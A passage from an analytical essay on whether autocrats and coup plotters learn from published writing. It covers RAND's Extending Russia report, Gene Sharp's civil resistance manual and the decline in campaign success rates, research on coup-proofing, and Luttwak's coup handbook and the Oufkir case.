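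But the Russian reading had some basis. The report's stated purpose was to find ways of putting strain on Russia, the American army sponsored it, and the United States later sent Ukraine far more weapons. This does not show that the report guided American policy. Washington had approved anti-tank missiles for Ukraine in 2017, two years before RAND published the report, and the invasion is an obvious explanation for the increase after 2022.

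The report does not explain Russian policy either, because Moscow had annexed Crimea and adopted its foreign-agent law years before the report appeared. The Kremlin may have read it as confirmation of what it already believed, which would count as awareness, but in public it used the report as a pretext.

In September 2022, a supposedly leaked RAND paper circulated in Europe, describing an American plan to use the war in Ukraine to weaken Germany's economy. RAND said the paper was fake. The forgery suggests that propagandists who lack a suitable report can write one, although a real report on RAND's own website is harder to dismiss.

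### Colour revolutions as a form of war

Russian officers had their own theory of Western strategy well before *Extending Russia* appeared. At the Moscow Conference on International Security in May 2014, three months after Yanukovych fled Ukraine, Russian military leaders described colour revolutions as a new form of warfare. In their account, Western governments organise protest against an unfriendly government and give military help to its opponents if protest is not enough. They applied this theory to Serbia, Libya, Syria and Ukraine. The American analyst Anthony Cordesman attended and published a detailed summary of the presentations.

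The idea then entered official policy. Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 lists among the features of modern conflict the use of political forces and social movements that outsiders fund and direct. This gives the theory more weight than a televised speech would, because a doctrine sets out what officers should prepare for. But the government also published the doctrine, so it was addressing foreign and domestic audiences too.

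The officers could have built the theory from events alone. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, and American money reached opposition groups in Serbia and Ukraine. The officers were wrong to treat these cases as stages in one plan and to ignore the citizens who had their own reasons to protest. Western strategy papers could make such a plan look more real, but a general who had watched events in Libya could believe in it without reading them. A ruler may also sincerely believe that protesters are foreign agents and still use the claim as a pretext.

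Analysts in Western democracies made a similar mistake when they read a rival's published analysis as his plan. In February 2013, Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, published an article arguing that non-military means were becoming more important in conflict, with the Arab Spring as an example. After Russia seized Crimea, many Western commentators read the article as the blueprint for a new Russian way of war. Mark Galeotti, who had coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", apologised for it in 2018 and explained that Gerasimov had mainly been describing what he thought the West was doing.

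### When a pretext changes the outcome

A pretext can still do harm if it makes repression less risky for the ruler. Suppose a ruler values a new law at 4 points and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of foreign sanctions that would lose him 10. His expected loss is 5, so he holds back. If a foreign text makes his critics hesitate and cuts the chance of sanctions to 30 per cent, his expected loss falls to 3 and he goes ahead. He learned nothing from the text, but he would not have acted without it, so the pretext meets the definition of decisive use.

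Foreign pressure sometimes restrains governments. According to Gershman and Allen, Russia softened the draft of its 2006 NGO law under American and European pressure, partly because it was about to host a G8 summit. Kyrgyzstan dropped an investigation into foreign-funded groups after protests from abroad.

Georgian Dream clearly hoped to reduce such costs. The Messenger's *The News in Brief* (2025) reports that parliament's speaker, Shalva Papuashvili, told critics to take complaints about any word or comma to the United States first. He repeated the comparison with the United States when the Venice Commission criticised the law. Geotimes' *აშშ FARA-ს კანონს ამკაცრებს* (2026) reports that when a congressional committee backed a stricter FARA in June 2026, the chair of the Georgian parliament's European integration committee called such protection natural and logical and likened it to Georgia's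 own measures.

This may not have achieved much abroad. The Venice Commission rejected the argument, and the human rights commissioner compared the law's intrusiveness to that of Russia's law. Washington would have found it awkward to condemn a translation of its own statute, but the administration was showing little interest in defending foreign NGOs anyway. The argument may have worked better on Georgian voters, many of whom want good relations with the West and could be told that their government was only doing what America does.

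The harm also depends on what else the government could have used as a pretext. A leading democracy's law is hard to replace, because critics in that country have to explain why their own law is acceptable and the copy is not. A think-tank report protects a government from criticism much less, since no critic has to defend it.

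## Campaign data and civil resistance manuals: did regimes learn to defeat published strategy?

A dictator could use a manual for overthrowing dictators not only as a pretext but also to learn how his opponents may proceed. The best-known such manual is Gene Sharp's *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, first published in 1993, which teaches civil resistance, the organised struggle of unarmed people. Several governments denounced the book, and civil resistance later began to fail more often. This is roughly what one would expect if regimes had read Sharp and learned to defeat his strategy, but it could also have several other causes.

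### What Sharp's manual argues and how it spread

RFE/RL traces the book to Sharp's trip to the Thai-Burmese border in the early 1990s, where Burmese opposition activists asked him for advice. He condensed his earlier scholarly work into 88 pages, which were published in Burmese.

Sharp starts from the premise that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. They need officials to collect taxes, police to make arrests and workers to run the power stations, and they can't govern if enough of these people refuse. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, illustrates the theory with workers who strike until their employer stops supporting politicians implicated in human rights abuses. The strike can separate the government from a business ally and win public sympathy. A campaign repeats this with one group after another until the army or the ruling party's leaders abandon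 the ruler.

Sharp advises against armed struggle because regimes nearly always have the stronger forces, and he wants activists to plan a strategy instead of improvising. The book lists 198 methods: 54 of protest and persuasion, such as banners and rude gestures; 103 of noncooperation, such as strikes and boycotts; and 41 of nonviolent intervention. In one method, "Lysistratic nonaction", women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men change their political behaviour.

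Another chapter describes the typical weaknesses of dictatorships, including subordinates who are afraid to report bad news and rivalries inside the ruling group. A dictator might find this chapter more useful than the 198 methods because he could use it as a list of faults to fix, though an experienced one would already know about most of them.

The book soon spread beyond Burma. Srdja Popovic, a leader of the Serbian movement Otpor, told RFE/RL that the group first encountered Sharp's ideas in April 2000 and that the ideas improved its training of activists. Otpor had existed since 1998, so the book helped a movement already under way. The Russian activist Oleg Kozlovsky found the book online soon after Ukraine's Orange Revolution and arranged a Russian translation. By 2009 it was available in 33 languages, and many readers had seen it only as a computer file, which security services could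 get just as easily.

### Denunciations in Burma, Venezuela and Iran

Burma's military junta was the first to react to Sharp's book. According to the history he added to later editions, the junta attacked the book heavily in 1995 and 1996, and as late as 2005 Burmese courts were imposing seven-year prison sentences for possessing a copy. This is good evidence that the junta knew about the book, and the severity of the sentences suggests it thought the book might help its opponents. The public attacks on a foreign author also served as a pretext. There is much less reason to think the junta learned how to repress opponents from it, because the Burmese army had crushed a nationwide uprising by shooting protesters in 1988, five years before the book appeared.

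In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez accused Sharp in 2007 of inspiring a "soft coup", while students were protesting against the closure of a television station. The accusation was a pretext, and it shows that Chávez or someone on his staff had heard of Sharp, but not that anyone had read him. Chávez had also survived an attempted coup in 2002 and a long oil industry strike that winter, so he had direct experience of mass noncooperation.

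Iran provides the most detailed evidence. According to RFE/RL, Iran's Intelligence Ministry produced a broadcast in February 2008 about Americans supposedly plotting against the regime, and named Sharp alongside Senator John McCain and the financier George Soros. In June 2009, millions of Iranians protested against the official result of a presidential election. That August, the authorities put more than 100 people on trial together. According to the *Tehran Times*, the indictment alleged that the protesters had carried out over 100 of Sharp's 198 "steps" towards a velvet revolution.

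Somebody in the Iranian state was certainly aware of Sharp's list of 198 methods, but the prosecutors' count of the methods used is weak evidence that the protesters were following it. A crowd that marches, chants, wears a common colour and mourns its dead has used several of the methods, whether or not anyone in it has heard of Sharp. He offered them as options for activists to choose from. The prosecutors presented them as steps to be followed in order, which suited the charge that foreigners had planned the unrest. Sharp warns opposition movements against taking direction from foreign powers. The indictment therefore clearly used his work as a pretext.

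Iran's government may have learned from Sharp's work, since the ministry knew of him well before the election. The authorities blocked text messages around election day and began arresting prominent reformists almost as soon as the polls closed, which is consistent with expecting organised protest and wanting to break it up early. But they could also have learned to expect it from watching the colour revolutions on television, or from 1979, when Iran's rulers came to power through strikes and mass demonstrations.

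An internal security service study that connected a passage in Sharp to a countermeasure would be much better evidence than a speech or an indictment. The Belarusian KDB's dossier might be such a study, but it is unknown whether it drew on Sharp.

### Success rates since 1900

If regimes learned to defeat Sharp's strategy, campaigns that used it should have begun to fail more often. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 "maximalist" campaigns between 1900 and 2019, meaning mass campaigns to remove a country's leaders or to win independence. Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the usual definition of success, which is that the government falls or the territory becomes independent because of the campaign and within a year of its peak. The table gives outcomes as shares of the 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

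| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| All campaigns, 1900–2019 | 325 | 303 |
| Succeeded | 51% | 26% |
| Had limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 only | under 34% | 8% |

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s the figure reached 65 per cent. Since then it has roughly halved. Meanwhile, 96 nonviolent campaigns began between 2010 and 2019, up from the previous record of 60 in the decade before.

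It is not clear exactly when the decline began. Chenoweth and Shay (2022), in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, use a related dataset and date it from 2001. If that is right, rulers learning from the colour revolutions cannot have started the decline, because most of those revolutions came later. Milošević had fallen in 2000, but most of the known countermeasures date from about 2005. Learning may still have made the decline worse.

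The popularity of civil resistance could also have lowered the success rate by attracting poorly prepared imitators. Suppose 45 of the 96 new campaigns were as well prepared as those of the 1990s and succeeded 65 per cent of the time, giving 29 successes, while the other 51 were hasty imitations and three of them succeeded. The overall rate would then be 32 out of 96, or 33 per cent, even though regimes had become no better at stopping well-prepared campaigns.

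### Why another Harvard figure is much lower

The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group that Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, reports on its website that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That is much bleaker than Chenoweth's article, which implies that at most two-thirds of nonviolent campaigns fell short, even if every limited success counts as a defeat.

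The extra years after 2019 cannot account for the gap. If 32 of 96 campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, more than 200 others would have had to fail since then, with no successes, to bring the rate down to 10 per cent. The definitions must differ. The Lab counts movements that demand democracy, while Chenoweth's 2020 figures cover any campaign to remove a leader or win independence, whatever the campaigners want afterwards. The Lab may also apply a stricter test of victory. Egypt's protesters removed Mubarak in 2011, so their campaign succeeded within a year of its peak, but the army took power two years later. If success requires lasting democracy, the campaign failed.

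This explanation is only likely, because the Lab does not define defeat or list its cases. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing decades. Chenoweth's series uses one definition throughout, so it is the better guide to whether something changed.

The choice of cases matters as much as the definition of success. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, by Chenoweth and Kang, includes movements for reform as well as revolution, and counts any that lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people. It lists 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018, more than four times as many as the 628 campaigns, although it covers a period half as long.

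### From 2020 to the Gen Z protests

No comparable rate exists for the years since 2019. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an update of the main dataset that will run to 2021 but gives no release date. For later years, there are only individual cases.

The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, an account of a 2025 meeting of activists and scholars, names South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh as recent victories, and Hong Kong, Georgia and Venezuela as places where mass protest struggled. It also reports that the overall success rate has fallen sharply in recent years.

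The Gen Z protests are a wave of movements led by people in their teens and twenties. In an early example, students in Bangladesh forced out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. Nepal's prime minister resigned in September 2025, a day after police fired on young protesters, and Madagascar's president fled the country that October. Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in 2024 but stayed in office, and Morocco's government outlasted the protests of 2025.

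By Chenoweth's definition, Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar would probably all count as successes. These cases don't show that the decline is over, because governments that fall get far more attention than protests that fail, and nobody has yet published a full list of the failures. In Madagascar an army unit took power, so by a democratic standard the outcome might count as a defeat. Nepal was an electoral democracy with short-lived coalition governments, which makes it a weak test of whether dictators have learned to handle protest.

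Students in Serbia had been protesting against President Aleksandar Vučić's government since late 2024, and in November 2026 their movement won a majority in parliament, according to Review of Democracy's *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview. Vučić had as good a chance as any ruler to learn how to defeat Otpor's methods, because he had been Milošević's information minister and had seen them from inside the government they helped to bring down.

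Serbia might still not count as a success. The largest march took place in Belgrade in March 2025, and if that was the campaign's peak, the election came about eight months too late for the one-year rule. Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that such standards hide real gains by focusing on whether a single cycle of protest removes a leader. Their objection is fair, but a looser definition would probably raise the success rates for earlier decades too.

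### Smart repression or weaker movements

Smart repression is repression designed to avoid the outrage that shooting at a crowd can provoke. Maksimovic and Raqib's examples in the interview include tax investigations, foreign-agent laws, surveillance, buying loyalty, and leaving the violence to others. Chenoweth adds infiltration, in which agents divide a movement or push it into violence before it has built broad support.

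Cebul explains why acting early can work so well. Sharp's theory relies on soldiers and police changing sides, which they are most likely to do when ordered to attack a large, peaceful crowd. If the government arrests the organisers a month earlier, or bankrupts their organisation, the crowd never gathers and the soldiers and police never get that order.

Chenoweth nevertheless concluded in 2020 that changes in the movements explained the decline better than changes in regimes. There were four:

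- Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. In a country of 50 million, that is a drop from 1.35 million people to 650,000.
- Movements relied too much on demonstrations and neglected strikes and other noncooperation, which do more to disrupt a regime.
- They organised online, which brings out a crowd quickly but leaves it without an organisation that can plan or negotiate. It also makes surveillance easier.
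- More than half had a violent fringe, up from between 30 and 35 per cent in the decades before 2010.

Chenoweth disputes the rival explanations partly on the grounds that people call a regime strong only until it falls. Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan looked immovable before protesters helped remove it in 2019.

But the two kinds of explanation overlap. Participation may have fallen because governments had closed the organisations that used to recruit people, and violent fringes may have grown because police agents encouraged them. In that case, smart repression works partly by shrinking crowds and increasing violence, and treating these as separate causes understates its importance. Causation could also run the other way, since a movement that is already small and badly organised is easier to infiltrate.

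The question remains open. Chenoweth's *About* page still described the decline as "puzzling" in late 2026. Participants in the Ash Center's 2025 meeting started from a list of 126 possible sources of authoritarian resilience, far too many to distinguish using data from a few hundred campaigns.

Maksimovic and Raqib put more weight on the regimes' actions than Chenoweth did. They think the theory still holds, but that governments modernised repression while movements reduced Sharp's strategy to street protest. Both have a stake in the answer, since Raqib runs the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded, and Maksimovic works for CANVAS, a training organisation that grew out of Otpor. If every failed campaign is explained by poor application of the theory, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

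Their account also complicates the idea that regimes defeated published strategy. Demonstrations are a small part of what Sharp recommended, and he warned against relying on improvisation. If recent movements mostly improvised demonstrations, many of the campaigns that failed were not following his advice, and a government could have learned to handle them without reading his book. A better test would compare improvised campaigns with ones that planned, trained and used strikes. If regimes had learned from Sharp, the planned campaigns should have lost more of their old advantage than the improvised ones.

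The claim that regimes read the manuals comes mostly from people who write or teach them. Hastings (2021), an American professor of conflict resolution, wrote that autocrats had perhaps benefited from research and educational material for activists, and that "we have given the entire playbook to them". He cites no regime that used such a text. His main example is Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose government disrupted social media and learned that movements organised online tend not to last. It could have learned both the tactic and the lesson from watching protests in Istanbul. Hastings also argues that trainers shouldn't hide their methods, because doing so would undermine public trust in civil resistance. He would rather develop new methods faster than autocrats can learn to counter them.

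### Violent campaigns as a comparison

Violent campaigns have been succeeding less often since the 1970s, and only 8 per cent have succeeded since 2010. Armed rebels don't follow Sharp's advice, so his book cannot have taught governments how to beat them. If regimes had learned mainly from manuals on civil resistance, nonviolent campaigns should have succeeded less often while violent ones succeeded about as often as before.

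Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones since 1900, and about four times as often since 2010. This suggests that something, such as better surveillance or more reliable support from foreign allies, has made governments harder to overthrow by any means. Like other shared shocks, such a change would produce much the same pattern as learning.

However, the comparison does not rule out learning. Violent campaigns had a particular reason to decline, because the superpowers stopped arming dozens of rebel groups after the Soviet Union broke up. The two declines may therefore have separate causes. The result also depends on whether one compares success rates by percentage points or by ratio. Nonviolent success has fallen by more than 30 percentage points since the 1990s. Violent success could have fallen as far only if it had been about 39 per cent in that decade,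 well above its long-run average of 26 per cent. So nonviolent campaigns have probably lost more percentage points, even though their lead as a ratio has grown.

### The 2026 replication dispute

Much of this research builds on *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Chenoweth and Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones, and argued that this was because nonviolent campaigns attract more people. Activists and journalists have cited the finding ever since.

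In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-ran the book's eight main regressions and got the same estimates. But the book's table marked the effect of nonviolence as highly significant in three models where it was not significant by itself. In the most complete model, the estimate was 0.43, with a standard error of 0.68. A footnote explained that the marks referred to the joint effect of nonviolence and the number of participants, but many readers must have missed it.

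Dworschak was also concerned about missing cases. Armed rebellions attract notice even when they fail, while a nonviolent movement that fails early may leave little trace. An earlier critic, Fabrice Lehoucq, had listed 13 South American campaigns that the dataset left out. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Chenoweth acknowledged that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

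Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, finding that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, that modest changes to the models removed the effect, and that some of the methods relied on implausible assumptions. They concluded that cross-national data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they did not claim that nonviolence backfires.

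Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026, the month Crabtree and Holbein's paper is dated. In August they released a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, whose title reads as a direct reply to Crabtree and Holbein. *Resistance is not futile* (2026), a separate study, gives them some support. It reports that ethnic minorities fared better with nonviolent than with violent tactics, although campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those of privileged groups.

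The dispute is about whether nonviolence caused success in data that end in 2006, so it doesn't directly affect the finding that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010. But it weakens the comparison with violent campaigns, because movements that take up arms may face harsher regimes to begin with.

Unrecorded failures are a bigger problem for the trend itself. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If researchers now record failed campaigns that they would have missed in the 1990s, the success rate will fall even if nothing else has changed. But this could hardly explain the whole decline. For the true 1990s rate to have been 34 per cent rather than 65, researchers would have had to miss about 90 failed campaigns for every 100 campaigns of any outcome that they recorded.

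A ruler who believed *Why Civil Resistance Works* would have concluded that peaceful crowds were about twice as dangerous to him as guerrillas, and might have moved money from the army to the riot police. If Crabtree and Holbein are right, he would have acted on a finding the data did not support.

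## Coup-proofing: did rulers take it from scholars, from patrons or from each other?

A ruler who moved money from his army to his riot police would be better prepared for crowds, but he might also give his officers a reason to overthrow him. Coup-proofing is his protection against those officers. Comparing dates is a simple test of where he learned it, since he cannot have taken a measure from scholarship if he adopted it before any scholar described it.

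### Practice before research

*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016), a research review, cites Ruth First's 1970 work on parallel armed forces and Claude Welch's 1976 work on splitting an army into rival groups. Donald Horowitz published a list of precautions for ethnically divided countries in 1985, and Quinlivan's article followed in 1999. The table compares these dates with those of early coup-proofing in the Middle East.

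| Measure | Early use | Early scholarly description |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal kin or members of the ruler's sect in command | Iraq from 1968, Syria by 1970 | Horowitz, 1985 |
| Parallel armed force | Saudi Arabia by 1929, Iraq from 1968, Syria after 1970 | First, 1970 |
| Overlapping security agencies | Iraq after 1973 | Quinlivan, 1999 |
| Frequent rotation of officers | Iraq and Libya in the 1980s | Between 1976 and 1996 |

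Rulers used every measure before scholars wrote about it, except possibly rotating commanders. The studies that Sudduth cites on rotation and related measures begin in 1976, before the best-known modern examples. But the emperors of Song China were already rotating commanders in the tenth century to stop them from building personal followings.

In Quinlivan's account, rulers adopted these measures after facing threats at home. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, put down a revolt by some of his own fighters in 1929, and the National Guard still recruits from the tribes that stood by him. In Iraq, the regime's only security chief nearly carried out a coup in June 1973, and the regime then created more security agencies. Hafez al-Asad, who had taken power in a coup, created a parallel force under his brother Rifaat. Rulers in the region had many examples to study, since plotters attempted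 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded.

The scholars were largely writing down old methods. Quinlivan took his list from Horowitz, who pointed out that colonial powers had long recruited soldiers on similar principles. In Syria, the French had drawn their officers mostly from minorities, including Asad's sect, the Alawites.

But dates don't always show whether a ruler learned a method from scholars or from other rulers. Aristotle described tyrants' spies in the fourth century BC, so a well-read ruler since then could have found some of these methods in a book, though Aristotle was himself describing existing practice. Asad set up his parallel force shortly after Luttwak's handbook appeared. A ruler who founded a second intelligence agency in 2005 could have copied a neighbour or read Quinlivan.

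Quinlivan traces none of the early decisions to a published study. In his account, the closest thing to expert advice is two surveys in Saudi Arabia in the 1970s, one on defence and one for the National Guard. The government then stationed the army in new military cities near the borders and placed large Guard units between the army and the capital. The surveys were internal planning and refined a division between the two forces that was already decades old. Quinlivan, who worked at RAND, wrote his own article because he wanted American planners to understand how a coalition might overthrow a regime like Saddam Hussein's.

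### Soviet patrons and their clients

Some rulers got coup-proofing from a foreign government. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, compiled data on every autocracy that had a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a regime's survival, while Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse. Casey's explanation is that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt highly effective methods of preventing coups, whereas Western patrons gave no such help and left their clients vulnerable to military overthrow.

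The Soviet Union had developed its methods through experience. During the Russian civil war, the Bolsheviks attached political commissars to the Red Army, partly to watch officers who had served the tsar. Decades later, a client state could adopt the same system from Soviet advisers without reading anything about it.

Soviet clients may have lasted longer for other reasons. Several were in Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops could rescue them. Others were revolutionary parties that had built their own armies before taking power, and such armies may be less likely to turn on the party, whoever its patron is. Casey's explanation would be strongest if similar regimes had suffered fewer coups after Soviet advisers arrived.

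*Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of political officers in dictatorships between 1950 and 2010, supports part of his argument. It found that the officers were very good at detecting coups but not at resisting them. A client that adopted only this part of the Soviet system would therefore discover more plots in time but would still need loyal troops to stop a coup that had begun.

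The clients did not necessarily choose these methods. If Moscow made them a condition of its support, a ruler may have been coup-proofed without learning much. In either case, the method reached him through people, which can also happen without a patron. According to Literary Hub, the security apparatus of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, shared many features of the Soviet model. Its security service was apparently founded by Haji Bakr, who had been an intelligence officer under Saddam and so did not need scholarship to learn how one agency could spy on another.

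### Rulers with similar coup histories

Rulers may also copy each other. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2015), in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, tested this for counterbalancing, using 3,497 yearly observations of 145 countries from 1976 to 2005. They measured how evenly a country divides its soldiers among rival ground forces:

N = 1 / Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub>²

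Here s<sub>j</sub> is force *j*'s share of all soldiers. A country with a single army scores 1. If the army has 60 per cent of the soldiers and a national guard has 40 per cent, the score is 1 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9.

Böhmelt and colleagues then tested whether rulers follow all other non-democracies or only countries that, like their own, had experienced coups. In the second version, a country counted for more if its last coup attempt and that of the ruler's country had happened at about the same time. Suriname and Argentina, for example, became peers in 1980, when Suriname had its first coup attempt. The study used a spatial regression like the one Glasius and colleagues used for NGO laws, with separate terms for each country and each year.

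Only countries with a shared history of coups appeared to influence each other. This is some evidence against the view that counterbalancing is obvious to every autocrat, because if it were, it should not matter whose example he could follow. The influence could also build up over time, because about 74 per cent of a country's score carries over from one year to the next. An influence that added 0.1 in its first year and then persisted would eventually add almost 0.4.

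But these peers may have been reacting separately to their own coups. Suppose two countries each have a coup attempt in 1980, and both rulers spend the next five years building up a presidential guard. Each country's score will then help predict the other's, even if neither ruler knows what the other is doing. The year terms would not correct for this. Böhmelt and colleagues controlled for wars, wealth, the size of the army and the time since the last major change of regime, among other things, but not for the time since a country's own last coup attempt.

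Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found evidence that rulers do react in this way. The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with the change elsewhere. It found a moderate but statistically significant increase after failed coups, illustrated with Sierra Leone and Turkey. At least part of the apparent influence between peers may therefore be rulers learning from failed coups against them.

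The measure also has the weakness that a small guard next to the palace barely changes the score, even though it may matter more than two divisions at the border. Iraq's Republican Guard was the regime's main protection against a coup in 1980, when it was a single large brigade.

Quinlivan thought that rulers rely on trial and error. Böhmelt and colleagues doubt this, because a mistake could be fatal. They cite figures on West African leaders between 1960 and 2004, of whom 14 died violently, 17 went into exile and 21 faced arrest when they lost power or later. But trial and error can still explain the methods found in regimes that survived. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had lasted, so his cases left out rulers whose experiments had failed.

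### What coup-proofing costs

Building a rival force to protect against a coup can provoke one, because army officers who see it happening may decide to act while they still can. Kyzym starts by asking how dictators manage to counterbalance the army despite this risk. A failed coup may give a ruler his best opportunity to do so, because it exposes disloyal officers and leaves the rest less able to object.

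The new force may itself become the threat. By 1984, Rifaat al-Asad's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, and his brother Hafez was recovering from a serious illness. Hafez suspected that Rifaat wanted to succeed him and called in other troops. The two sides faced each other for about a month until Rifaat backed down, and he later went into exile. Hafez survived because he had more than one parallel force. This supports building several forces that can check one another, but maintaining them can become expensive.

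The number of loyal recruits is limited too. The Alawites made up about 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 men for every 1,000 Syrians. A government may need as many as 20 per 1,000 to keep order in an internal conflict, as in Northern Ireland. A ruler who depends on one small group therefore has to recruit outsiders when he most needs soldiers.

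Saddam faced the trade-off between a loyal army and a capable one in the war with Iran. By March 1987 he feared defeat, so the regime expanded the Republican Guard from about seven brigades to 28 and recruited more for ability than for family ties. After the Gulf War, he formed a Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting him from the ordinary Republican Guard. He evidently understood the trade-off at least twelve years before Quinlivan published on it.

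Statistical studies confirm the trade-off. Sudduth describes a study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999, which found that attackers that had done more coup-proofing than their opponents lost more soldiers for each enemy they killed. Research on sub-Saharan Africa found that removing rival ethnic groups from power made coup attempts less likely, but Böhmelt and colleagues cite it as evidence that doing so also raised the risk of civil war. Bou Nassif argues in *Endgames* that past coup-proofing also influenced how Arab officers acted during the 2011 uprisings.

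A ruler may accept these weaknesses knowingly. Saddam lost the Gulf War but stayed in power for another twelve years, so an army that fought badly but did not overthrow him may have suited him well enough. Sudduth also cites evidence that rulers who weaken their armies this way compensate with alliances or weapons of mass destruction.

### Whether the research could help a ruler

Some rulers make mistakes that are harder to explain as a deliberate trade-off. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. In Guinea in 2021, the officer who took power commanded a special forces unit that the president had created only a few years earlier. In Niger and Gabon in 2023, the commanders of the presidential guards took power. If such rulers read little of the research, they will probably keep making mistakes it could have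 helped them avoid, but this also means published findings could still help them.

The findings most useful to a ruler would be those he could not easily work out from events in his own country. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, combined cross-national data with 16 case studies to find out why counterbalancing works. According to Hamilton College, where she teaches, she found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. A ruler who accepted this would have reason to worry less about the number of his forces and more about what their members would lose if he fell. Her 2020 book also covers the disadvantages of counterbalancing, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* (2021).

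Even here, Saddam gave his security men a powerful reason to resist the regime's overthrow decades before De Bruin explained why this mattered. They had taken part in so many of its crimes that they could not expect to survive its fall. When Kurdish rebels captured one prison, all 300 of its defenders died.

A ruler who did read the research would also find support both for and against creating another armed force. De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. Sudduth cites a study by Powell in which the number of rival forces had no effect on coups, though having more paramilitaries relative to regular soldiers reduced both attempts and successes. In another study, by Böhmelt and Pilster, the risk of an attempt first fell and then rose as counterbalancing increased, but counterbalancing had no effect on success.

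Scholars also disagree about training. Quinlivan thought that skilled officers were less likely to attempt a coup, because they would want more troops and a detailed plan, which would require more conspirators and make discovery more likely. Much of the work that Sudduth reviews describes rulers who instead protect themselves by restricting joint exercises and promoting loyal officers over competent ones. It is also unclear whether higher pay protects rulers. Countries with larger military budgets have more successful coups, which may be because money strengthens plotters or because frightened governments spend more.

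For now, the case that rulers learned coup-proofing from their own experience and from patrons is stronger than the case that they learned it from scholars. The research could still help a ruler who has little experience and no patron. Elected governments, such as Niger's in 2023, can also use the findings to protect themselves from their armies. Plotters can use them too. If presidential guards resist coups because they expect to lose everything if one succeeds, a plotter can promise the guards' officers that they will keep their jobs.

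## Coup histories and court records: do plotters rely on written guides?

Books that look like manuals for coup plotters have existed since at least 1931, when the Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte published *Technique du coup d'état* in Paris. Evidence that anyone used them comes mainly from their authors, police searches after failed plots, and the plotters' own writing.

### The handbooks

Malaparte treated seizing a modern state as a technical problem and said he wanted to show governments how to defend themselves. He mocked Hitler in the book's last chapter, and the Nazis banned the book.

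Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* followed in 1968, when he was 26 and working for a consultancy that served oil companies. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of the first edition, called him a cross between Walter Mitty and Machiavelli and noted that he had no practical experience. In the preface to a revised edition, Luttwak (2016) denies that he meant to write a real do-it-yourself manual. He wanted to explain politics in newly independent states, whose prospects he thought Western intellectuals badly overrated.

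The book has gone through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. A contributor to Lawfare, an American website on law and security, bought his copy for an undergraduate course on political violence. So many students, officers and historians own the book that a plotter's having a copy is little evidence that he relied on it.

A reviewer for the Small Wars Journal found a later book, *How to Stage a Military Coup*, entertaining but superficial, and recommended it to novice historians.

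### General Oufkir's copy

Luttwak writes that people have occasionally told him his book guided various coups. The earliest case for which he claims firm evidence is Morocco in 1972. On 16 August, air force jets fired on the airliner bringing King Hassan II home from France. The king survived, and Mohammad Oufkir, his defence minister and the suspected organiser, was dead by the end of the day.

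Luttwak told the story again about eight years after the preface, in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Stage a Coup*. The two versions differ.

| | 2016 preface | Later interview |
|---|---|---|
| Oufkir's death | Someone found him dead of several gunshot wounds | The king walked into his office and shot him |
| The book | A search of his study turned up a heavily annotated, bloodstained French copy on the desk | He bled to death over a copy |
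| His motive | He apparently resented being second to the king | He was devoted to the royal house and wanted a worthier member of it on the throne |

The Moroccan government said at the time that Oufkir had killed himself. Time's *Et Tu, Oufkir?*, published soon after the attack, cites Moroccan sources who said he had planned to kill the king's heirs as well. That account is hard to reconcile with the motive Luttwak gave in the interview.

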